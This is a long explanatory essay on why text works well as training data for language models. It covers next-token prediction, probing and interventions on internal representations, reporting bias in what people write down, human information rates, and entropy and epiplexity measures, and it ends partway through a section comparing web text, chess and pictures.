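# Why Text Is Good Training Data, and What Language Models Learn About the World from It

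## Language models, internal representations and three claims about text

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large amount of text until it can predict, with some accuracy, how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. A model trained this way can name the capital of Denmark, and researchers have estimated the latitude and longitude of thousands of places from the numbers inside one. Models may learn this much about the world partly because of what text is like. It packs a lot of information into little space, it contains comparatively little noise, and people chose what to put in it. Each of these properties could explain some of what models learn, though perhaps less than it seems to.

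### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program gives the model the start of a passage, for instance from an encyclopedia article, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This procedure is called next-token prediction, and a large training run repeats it over trillions of tokens.

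Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, offers "The capital of Denmark is" as an opening whose continuation depends on knowledge of the world. Suppose that a half-trained model gives "Copenhagen" a probability of 1/2, "a" (as in "a busy port") 1/8 and "London" 1/1024, and spreads the rest over other tokens. The surprise of a token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. "Copenhagen" would then come with 1 bit of surprise, "a" with 3 bits and "London" with 10. The average over a text of n tokens is the loss:

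loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(token i | the tokens before it)

Papers that use natural logarithms report the loss in nats instead (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If further training raises the probability of "Copenhagen" to 0.9, the surprise at that token falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits. Storing a fact about Denmark therefore lowers the loss wherever the fact helps to predict a word.

Some tokens teach much more than others. Wei contrasts the word after "working on large language", which almost anyone can guess, with the word after "Jason Wei's favorite color is", which a stranger cannot. The colour carries more bits, but learning it helps with hardly any other text. Wei also describes the loss as a weighted average over a huge number of small tasks, including grammar, translation, arithmetic and comma placement. A lower loss therefore means better prediction overall, but it doesn't show which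 facts the model has learned. Researchers examine the model's internal representations to find that out.

### Reading a representation and changing it

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is the same in every sentence. A series of layers then reworks the vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the opening "New Orleans is in". The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector for the final word, "in", so any information about New Orleans that favours "Louisiana" must be in that vector by then. Each vector the model computes along the way is a representation. In Llama-2, a family of Meta models used in many of these experiments, a representation has between 4,096 and 8,192 unlabelled numbers.

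A probe is a simple predictor, separate from the model, that tries to supply the label. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The researcher picks the weights that best fit a set of names with known answers, then tests the probe on other names. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* with 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They ran each name through Llama-2, saved the representation at its last token and fitted a probe for latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to fit it. A more flexible, non-linear probe reached only 93%, which suggests that the information is in a form that weighted sums can extract.

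That result is impressive, but a probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising individual words. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, researchers therefore introduced control tasks, which give words random labels and check whether the probe learns those too. Even when a probe isn't just memorising, it may reveal little about what training achieved. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two hidden coordinates and fed scrambled versions of them to untrained networks with random parameters. Once a network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. Their experiments covered simulations and vision models, so they do not show that the map in Llama-2 is an artefact, but they do show why a high score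 needs to be compared with a baseline, such as an untrained network. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes can recover coordinates even from simple word embeddings, which are learned only from how often words appear near each other.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information that a probe recovers. The researcher changes the representation while the model is running, lets the remaining layers finish, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model favours "are" after "People". If an edit changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should favour "is". Another method deletes a property instead of replacing it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the information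 that a linear classifier could use to recover a property such as part of speech, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed. They warned that non-linear traces of the property may survive, and that the deletion can also remove features that merely correlate with it.

A probe can accurately read information from a model's internal representations along a direction that the model hardly uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people to Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, with prompts that ended "was born in 19". A probe fitted by ordinary least squares had the lowest error on those names. The researchers then took a prompt about one person, say someone born in the 1920s, and swapped in the value that a person born in the 1980s had along the probe's direction. The predicted decade barely moved. Its average squared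 distance from the new person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, read birth years less accurately on the same names but reduced that distance to 7.1.

This happens because, along each independent direction of variation in the representations, least squares sets the weight to the covariance with birth year divided by the variance. Where the variance is tiny, a chance correlation gets a very large weight. Testing on new names exposed the faulty probe in Llama-2, because its error rose above the other probe's. In a small artificial model, the same kind of probe still predicted well on new data, but intervening with it had almost no effect on the output, so only the intervention revealed the fault.

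Interventions can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that an edit may disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the normal one. The survey treats a successful edit as evidence of causal influence but does not call it an explanation.

### Three claims about text

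The claim about information density has a well-known source in image research. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) called language "highly semantic and information-dense". They argued that a model can often restore a missing patch of a photograph from its neighbours with little understanding of the objects in the scene. They used this to explain why their image model learned well with 75% of the patches hidden, while BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in blanks, typically had 15% of its tokens hidden. Hiding more of each picture raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the image model's representations from 54.6% to 73.5%. This is good evidence that pixels are redundant, but indirect evidence about text, which the experiment did not include.

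If density matters, a model should learn more reusable structure from text than from the same amount of images, or with the same amount of computation, where reusable structure means regularities it can store and apply to new tasks. The claim would be false if a model trained on images under the same conditions learned as much reusable structure. Counting bits can't test the claim, because a page of random letters has more bits per character than any novel but contains no regularities to learn.

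Noise is training text that misleads the model or does not help it predict good text, and it ranges from random characters to false statements. If text works well as training data because it contains little noise, adding noise should make the model worse. If a model trained on heavily corrupted text did about as well as one trained on the clean version, the low level of noise could hardly be the reason text works well. The kind of noise may matter as much as the amount, since scrambled characters are easier to tell from ordinary prose than a grammatical but false sentence is.

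The third property is human selection. Text records what somebody noticed, put into words and thought worth writing down. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) call text "a lossy compression of reality", meaning a shortened record that has permanently lost some detail. They intend this as a criticism, and they train their own models on images and video as well as text. The phrase can also be read more favourably, because what survives the compression is largely what people cared to keep.

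If this account is right, a model should know what people remark on and miss what they leave unsaid, even when the unsaid thing is common and simple. Equal performance on both would be evidence against the account. Gurnee and Tegmark's results slightly support it. Their method explained 91% of the variation for places around the world but only 36% for places within New York City, where they had expected a weak result because most of the places are obscure. The comparison is badly confounded, though, because telling two Brooklyn schools apart takes much finer resolution than telling Denmark from Peru.

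These properties often occur together, but data can have one without the others. A weather station's log may have very little noise, but it is repetitive and nobody picked out the interesting readings. Gossip is highly selected but often wrong. An experiment that varies only noise therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim about selection.

### Four tests for encoding a fact

In machine learning, any internal vector counts as a representation, but philosophers usually require more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares an internal state with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and it works as a map when somebody can use that information to find their way. Somebody who could use the map only to mop up spilled milk would not be using that information. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly suggests that information in one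 brain area may not count as a representation if it never reaches the rest of the system.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned such worries into criteria for deciding when an internal state resembles a belief. They ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use, all of which come in degrees. For facts in general, their list suggests four tests:

- a probe can read the fact from the representation
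- what it reads is correct
- the model uses it to produce its output
- it fits with related facts, across different situations

None of them is enough on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that in any practical set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe may be detecting one of those instead.

The location of Copenhagen shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a model has stored only that Copenhagen is in Denmark. A linear probe can still return coordinates, because it can learn during fitting to convert "in Denmark" into the average position of Danish places, in which case the map is in the probe rather than the model. A location is therefore readable, and it looks roughly right on a world map, but it is off by more than a hundred kilometres because Copenhagen lies at the country's eastern edge. If we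 replace the coordinates with Madrid's and the model still completes "The bridge from Copenhagen leads to" with "Malmö", it was not using them. And if it puts Malmö just across the water in one passage and a day's drive away in another, the location does not fit with related facts either.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own result and tested it by fitting probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Llama-2 thus seems to represent some real geography, though the researchers called the evidence weak and could not rule out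 a hierarchy of regional markers.

A model trained on a much smaller world gives clearer evidence that models use their internal representations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a model trained on a taxi's random walks through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. They changed the model's encoding of the taxi's position to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the model's next move completed the trip from there. It did in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

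Testing whether a learned fact fits with related facts requires a different kind of question. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes further training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The test questions were about the place's country, its name and the food people eat there. The distances contain no information about food, so to answer reliably, a model must connect the location it inferred with what it learned in earlier training.

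A model can also represent a fact correctly and still make errors. On journeys much longer than those in its training, the Manhattan model made an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides, although a probe could still identify the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these errors to interference between the model's overlapping representations of different intersections. Its map was largely accurate, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. Wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, just as a good probe score is weak evidence that it uses one.

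## How people select what gets written down

When somebody witnesses a motorcycle accident, very little of what they see gets written down where a language model could learn from it. Whether this selection helps a model depends on what people keep and why, which psychologists and linguists were studying long before language models existed.

### From the senses to speech

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on about 10 bits of information per second, while their senses take in roughly a billion. The first figure comes from tasks with a clear standard of success, such as typing. An expert typist copies 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character adds only about 1 bit of information for someone who has read the preceding text, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. The measure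 counts only what changes the outcome of the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing because the text stays the same.

Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. The fastest person to memorise a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits managed about 5. They also list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

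The billion bits come from the eye, which has about 6 million cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina that can each transmit about 270 bits per second. This calculation overstates the gap. Zheng and Meister subtract the predictability of English from the typist's output, but they add up the cones as if each sent independent information, although neighbouring cones often receive almost the same light. They put the capacity of the optic nerve, which carries the signal after the retina has compressed it, at 100 million bits per second or less. With that figure, the ratio of input to behaviour falls from 100 million to 10 million.

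The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the low figure in the comparison. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their objection, which is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would vastly raise the rate, but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Writing is a conscious task, so the low figure applies to text even if it is wrong for the body as a whole. Unconscious control of movement is also hard to write about, since people who catch themselves when they stumble mostly can't say how they did it.

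The best-known estimate for speech is higher, at about 39 bits per second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that languages convey information at about this rate despite large differences in speaking speed. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by the French research organisation CNRS. The researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which they calculated from how well the previous syllable predicts it. Vietnamese speakers, for example, produce fewer syllables per second than Spanish speakers, but each syllable carries more information.

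A single syllable is very little context, though. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model with a context of 128 tokens, more than half a minute of talk, to measure how surprising each word was in recorded English conversations. They got about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second, a third of the earlier figure. For example, a listener who has just heard that people should eat more fish because it provides something healthy is hardly surprised by "protein", even though it is a rare word.

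One team counted syllables and the other counted words, but *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) shows that the choice of unit would make no difference if the true probabilities were known. If "York" always followed "New", for example, it would add no bits, whether we counted one unit or two. Real models are imperfect, so the unit matters somewhat. On English audiobooks, Kamper measured about 30 bits per second for individual speech sounds and 28 for words. A much larger model reading ordinary spelling brought the rate down to about 25. Audiobooks contain less filler than conversation, which may explain part of the remaining difference from Bergey and DeDeo. The figure of 39 is therefore the rate for a listener who remembers only one syllable, and the true rate for English is probably well below it.

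None of these numbers measures how much a sentence tells anyone about the world. Kamper says explicitly that the bits measure information in the sequence of sounds, not in the speaker's message. A stranger's surname may carry more bits than the news that a bridge has collapsed. The rates do show that people discard nearly everything their senses deliver before they speak or write. To find out whether they keep the useful part, we have to look at the words they use and the topics they choose.

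### Words as ready-made categories

The witness to the motorcycle accident has to describe it in an existing vocabulary. Xie and Alanwar compare a vocabulary to a codebook, a lookup table that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes up a few bytes and a photograph of one takes up a few hundred thousand, but the word is enough because the listener already knows what cars are like. Earlier generations decided which things have words, so they had done part of the selecting long before the accident.

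Colour words are a good place to study this selection because researchers can put the same colour chips in front of speakers of any language. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) treated colour naming as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their framework, the best set of colour words is the one that minimises

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

Here M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the colour the listener tries to work out. I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. The first term measures how complex the naming system is, the second measures how accurately it informs the listener, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. A language with a single colour word has zero complexity, and its listeners learn nothing from the word about which colour the speaker means. Two equally common words, say for light and dark, convey at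 most 1 bit. Separate words for 256 equally common shades could convey 8 bits, but everybody would have to learn 256 words.

Xie and Alanwar report that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages lie close to the optimum, meaning that each gives its speakers nearly as much accuracy as a system of that complexity can. The languages draw different boundaries between colours, though. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, unlike English. Other researchers have found similar results for the names of containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense.

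The optimum depends on how speakers see colours and how often they need to mention each one, so the finding is evidence that words follow the distinctions people need. Those distinctions may or may not matter for anything else. Xie and Alanwar describe a comparison of 20 languages, most of which express smells less consistently than anything else people sense. English speakers tend to name the source, as in "like a banana". But speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name them as consistently as colours. A model trained on English therefore learns coarser distinctions between smells than people are able to express.

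Words also have to follow one another in some order, and the order affects how hard they are to predict. Futrell and Hahn (2024), in *Linguistic Structure from a Bottleneck on Sequential Information Processing*, argue that languages keep this difficulty low. They measure it by predictive information, the amount that a predictor must know about the past of a sequence to predict its future as well as possible:

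E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

In this sum, h₁ is the average uncertainty about a symbol without any context, h₂ is the uncertainty given one previous symbol, and so on, and h is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context. Suppose the uncertainty is 3 bits without context, 1.5 bits after one symbol and 1 bit from then on. E is then 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 bits. If someone rearranges the language so that the helpful symbol always comes one place earlier, the uncertainties become 3, 3 and 1, and E rises to 4 bits. Both versions are equally unpredictable with unlimited context, but a reader has to remember more to predict the second.

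Futrell and Hahn first tested simple artificial languages that encode the outcomes of three weighted coin flips in three binary letters. Of all the unambiguous codes, the ones with the lowest predictive information were exactly those that give each coin its own letter. When the researchers made two of the coins strongly correlated, the best code by this measure encoded that pair as a unit. They see the same pattern in the word "cats". Furriness, whiskers and other feline features usually occur together, so one word covers them all. The number of animals varies independently, so it gets its own ending. If this is right, even a language's vocabulary contains information about which properties go together in the world, and a model receives that information from text alone.

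Real languages mostly fit the theory. In all 61 languages whose vocabularies Futrell and Hahn examined, the actual words had lower predictive information than versions with their sounds scrambled. Adjective–noun pairs in 12 languages also had lower predictive information than most artificial alternatives. The more common an order of noun, adjective, numeral and determiner is around the world, the lower its predictive information tended to be (a correlation of −0.69). This evidence covers single words and short phrases, not connections across a page or more, such as a clue in chapter one that identifies the murderer in chapter twenty. It also does not explain how languages came to be this way.

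Futrell and Hahn think this structure is why language models have succeeded, and they point to earlier work in which neural networks struggled with languages that lack it. They compared languages, not models, so this is more a plausible inference than a result. The structure also explains only part of what models learn. Ease of prediction helps a model learn grammar quickly, but a model would learn nothing about accidents or anything else from a text that was easy to predict throughout.

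### What people leave unsaid

People may not write down what they see, even when they have the words for it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People wrote about being late 15 times as often as about being on time. Phrases such as "her eyes" or "my eye" occurred 18.5 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" occurred 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has a spleen.

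Crashes make a better test because there are official statistics on them. For each kind of crash, Gordon and Van Durme compared the number in the United States in 2006 with the number of times the web text mentioned a crash or accident of that kind. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
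| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the differences between the rows mean much. An aeroplane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Anybody who judged the danger of travel by these mentions would fear planes more than motorcycles, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

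Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The first is leaving out what the listener already knows or can easily infer, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a norm of conversation. People mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but seldom that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. The second is talking about what interests people, whether or not it is common. This can work against the first habit. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed even when nobody finds it surprising, but not the number of chipmunks affected. The balance between the two habits differs by genre, so the mix of newspapers, novels and encyclopedias in a training set matters, as does how developers filter web pages.

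Readers can still infer some of what people leave out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme recommended that programs for extracting facts from text use such sentences. At the time, these programs mostly counted explicit statements. Next-token prediction rewards a model for using the implied information, without any special design. A model that has learned that dropped glasses often break will assign a higher probability to "but it didn't" after "I dropped the glass", which lowers its loss.

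However, training also pushes models to reproduce the bias. A model that predicted sentences about breathing as often as people breathe would have a very high loss. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found both effects. Because the models they tested could generalise, they estimated the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned actions, outcomes and properties better than simple text counts would. But they also overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones, sometimes exaggerating the bias in their training text.

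Those models were tiny by current standards, but more text of the same kind will not correct the proportions, because a bigger sample from the same writers mentions murder and breathing in the same ratio. More text does help with facts that are scarce but not absent. Forty-seven thousand mentions are few compared with 18.5 million, but they are enough to learn that people have spleens, and a larger model has more room to store what it read only a few times. So we should expect large models to know most of the unremarkable facts that writers mention in passing, and to be wrong mainly about how common things are when no one has published the figures. Figures for plane crashes are published, so a model that learned them could correctly answer how common crashes are while still putting far too many in its stories.

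Models will therefore not necessarily miss what people leave unsaid, because a text can assume a fact without stating it. Reporting bias should do the most harm when writers neither state a fact nor rely on it in what they do state. Facts about colour may come close to this. Xie and Alanwar note that people born blind, who learn about the appearance of animals largely from language, agree well with sighted people about shape, texture and size but less well about colour.

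### A sample of the world or a copy of its readers

This selection could be good for a model, because it may make text a sample of the world weighted by importance. People attend to what affects them, keep words for the distinctions they need and write about what others will want to know. An aeroplane crash can kill hundreds of people and lead to new safety rules for a whole industry, so perhaps it deserves thousands of times as many mentions as a dented bumper. A model that learned from such a sample would use little of its limited capacity on unimportant things like pebbles and shadows.

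Important things are not always newsworthy. Breathing matters more to every reader than any murder does, but writers leave it out because readers breathe too. They write for people who have bodies, have dropped things and have seen other people's faces, so what they publish supplements that experience. A model trained only on text lacks the experience and has to reconstruct it from what writers assume their readers know.

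*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion. The roboticist Sergey Levine argues that language models have abilities resembling those of the human mind because people had already done the thinking and written down the results. A model trained to predict those results can recover them without the ability that produced them, which is the ability to learn from experience. Levine therefore rejects the inference that the mind may work by a simple procedure similar to the one models learn by. That inference follows the reasoning physicists apply to Hooke's law, which they take to be the right description of a spring because it is simple and predicts well.

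Both readings predict that a model will know the capital of Denmark and the location of the reefs, and both hold that this knowledge reaches the model through people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) starts from that second point. It argues that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that we should not think of them primarily as intelligent agents. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi compare models to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies.

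Zheng and Meister's figures suggest how valuable such a technology could be. They calculate that a person who absorbed information as fast as a champion card memoriser, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, so no one could read more than a small fraction of what a model is trained on. Models also seem to have begun to affect the culture they draw on. Xie and Alanwar report that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release.

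Calling models a cultural technology explains where their knowledge comes from, but not what they can do with it. Unlike a library, a language model can run experiments if developers connect it to a laboratory, and developers now routinely train models further by trial and error. Levine disagrees with the favourable reading about whether the knowledge a model got from text then helps it learn from experience.

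A simulated world whose rules nobody has written about could test whether a model has learned from text which features of a situation tend to matter, or has only recovered the products of human thought. More questions about known facts will not settle this. The model would act in the simulation and observe the results, and human volunteers would get the same number of attempts. A second model of the same design, not trained on text, would show how much the text contributed. Some of the rules should contradict familiar ones, so that heavy objects float, for example, or glass bends and rubber shatters. If the model has learned which features tend to matter, it should detect the unfamiliar rules and adjust to them about as quickly as people do. If it has only recovered the products of human thought, it should do well where the simulation resembles the world people have described, but elsewhere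 it should keep making familiar predictions, such as that glass will break, even after many observations to the contrary.

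## How much learnable information text carries, compared with images and video

Even a small colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, takes up about 150,000 bytes uncompressed, as much as 25,000 words of English. But models do not learn in proportion to the raw data they receive. Training on text, rather than video, gave them abilities that carry over to many other tasks. Either the extra bytes in pictures contain little that a model can learn, or models are bad at learning from them.

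### A child's eyes and a model's library

The best-known comparison is by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who estimated in a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it, not from language.

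Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out LeCun's sum line by line. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 nerves × 1,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

Ten trillion tokens at 2 bytes each make 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child is ahead by a factor of almost 60.

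The least certain number is the 10 bytes per fibre. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both, instead of LeCun's 20. At that rate, the child receives about six times as many bytes as the language model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a later version of the argument, in which the child and the model each receive roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Video as a whole still contains far more bytes than text, since a model could train on recordings from thousands of cameras.

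But bytes measure storage, not how much a model can learn. At 20 megabytes per second, an hour of looking at a blank wall produces 72 gigabytes of data, with nothing new to learn after the first second. LeCun accepts that video is redundant and regards this as an advantage, because a model that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs parts that depend on each other. That is true up to a point, but when data is as redundant as the view of the wall, more of it doesn't help.

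### How predictable English is

Entropy is the unpredictability that remains in data for a given predictor, so it excludes this kind of redundancy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured it for English in 1951 with a guessing game. A person read the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took.

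Someone who guessed in exactly the same way could reconstruct the passage from the record of guesses, by making their first guess wherever the record has a 1 and their second wherever it has a 2. The text therefore can't contain more information than the record does. If the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%, the record has an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter, so the text has at most that much. Text written with 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.75 bits per letter.

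Shannon had earlier estimated the entropy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, using statistics on sequences of up to eight letters. The people in his guessing game could use grammar, meaning and everything else they knew, and their guesses gave an estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, later ran the game on artificial predictors whose entropy was known and concluded that the true value for English is probably 1.1 bits or less.

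A language model can be tested on the same game without repeated guesses, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) used these probabilities to measure how far back useful context reaches. Shannon had thought that his players gained little from seeing more than about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on long web pages and measured the average surprise per character after different amounts of context. The average was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or several pages, with no sign of levelling off. Part of the fall came from tokens that the models could predict with near certainty once they had more context.

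The researchers also counted pairs of characters directly, in case the models were producing this pattern themselves, and found that characters thousands of places apart are very slightly correlated. Sentences probably depend directly on what the writer said pages earlier. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that if long context helped only by revealing the topic, the remaining words would have to carry less than half a bit per character once the topic was known, which is very little. This evidence of long-range dependence is an important addition to Futrell and Hahn's evidence about the structure of language, which covered only words and short phrases.

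Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and its entropy, unlike theirs, seemed to level off, though that could be because the models had been trained on less of it. A model trained for the study learned to use short contexts quickly and long ones much more slowly.

### Separating structure from randomness

English thus has low entropy, but entropy doesn't measure how much there is to learn from data. A page filled with the letter A has even lower entropy than English, and there is almost nothing to learn from it. Random pixels have the highest entropy possible (8 bits each with 256 shades of grey), yet they contain no regularities, and neither does a page of random letters. The useful part of data consists of regularities that are neither obvious nor too complicated to learn, so a measure of it has to be low for both a picture of a blank wall and television static.

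Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose such a measure, which they call epiplexity, or structural information. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a fixed amount of computing time T, and they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data, averaged over the datasets that the same source could have produced, so that memorising one of them does not reduce the total. For the program with the smallest total, the length is the structural information in the data and the remaining surprise is the random part.

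For one million characters of English, a program that treats all 27 symbols as equally likely might be 1,000 bits long and leave 4.75 million bits of surprise, for a total of about 4.75 million. A program that encodes common spellings might need 50,000 bits and leave 2.5 million, for a total of 2.55 million. One that also encodes vocabulary and grammar might need 400,000 bits and leave 1.5 million, for a total of 1.9 million. If a fourth, more detailed program needed 900,000 bits and left 1.2 million, the total would rise to 2.1 million. The third program has the smallest total, so the structural information in the text is that program's length, 400,000 bits. For random pixels, the very short program that treats all shades as equally likely already gives the smallest total, so their structural information is close to zero.

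How much there is to learn from data depends on how much time the learner has, because data produced by a simple rule can look random to a learner that can't work out the rule in time. A pseudorandom number generator, the kind of program that encryption relies on, stretches a short secret number into a long sequence. Someone with unlimited time could try every secret number until they found the one that produced the sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any learner with a realistic time limit, the sequence has almost maximum randomness and almost no structure.

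They illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The programs that generate the rows are tiny and almost identical, but the models learned the pattern almost immediately under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving for as long as they trained under a third. Only the third rule produced much structural information.

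### Reading the amount from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and estimate how much information each one has learned. Their simpler method needs only the curve of a model's loss during training. They add up the model's loss on each new batch of data before it trains on that batch. This total includes both the information left in the data and the information the model learned from it. They then subtract the finished model's loss on the same data. The difference is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, and it estimates how much the model learned.

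Suppose that three models each read five blocks of 1,000 tokens, with these average losses in bits per token:

| Data | Loss in each block | Area above the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 bits |
| A repeating pattern | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1,000 bits |
| Text | 8, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 8,000 bits |

For the text, the loss exceeds its final value of 3 bits per token by 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. Each excess applies to 1,000 tokens, so the total is 8,000 bits. The pattern scores low because the model learns it almost at once.

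This estimate can make data look richer than it is when the model learns slowly. If a slower model trained on the same text had losses of 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3, it would end at the same loss, but the area would be 11,000 bits. To limit this, the researchers tune the learning rate and the size of the model. They also use a stricter method, in which a "student" model trains on text generated by a "teacher" model, and they add up how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at each step. This gives an actual recipe for rebuilding the student, and they can count the recipe's length. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long to run and typically gives results several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

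### Web text, chess and small pictures

Finzi and colleagues applied the stricter method to web pages, chess games and 32 × 32 pixel greyscale pictures. They trained models with up to 160 million parameters to predict the pages and games one character at a time and the pictures one pixel at a time. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens. A figure caption gives 1 billion, but the main text and the description of the experiments both give 5 billion. That figure also fits the computing budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about what the largest model would need to train on 5 billion tokens.

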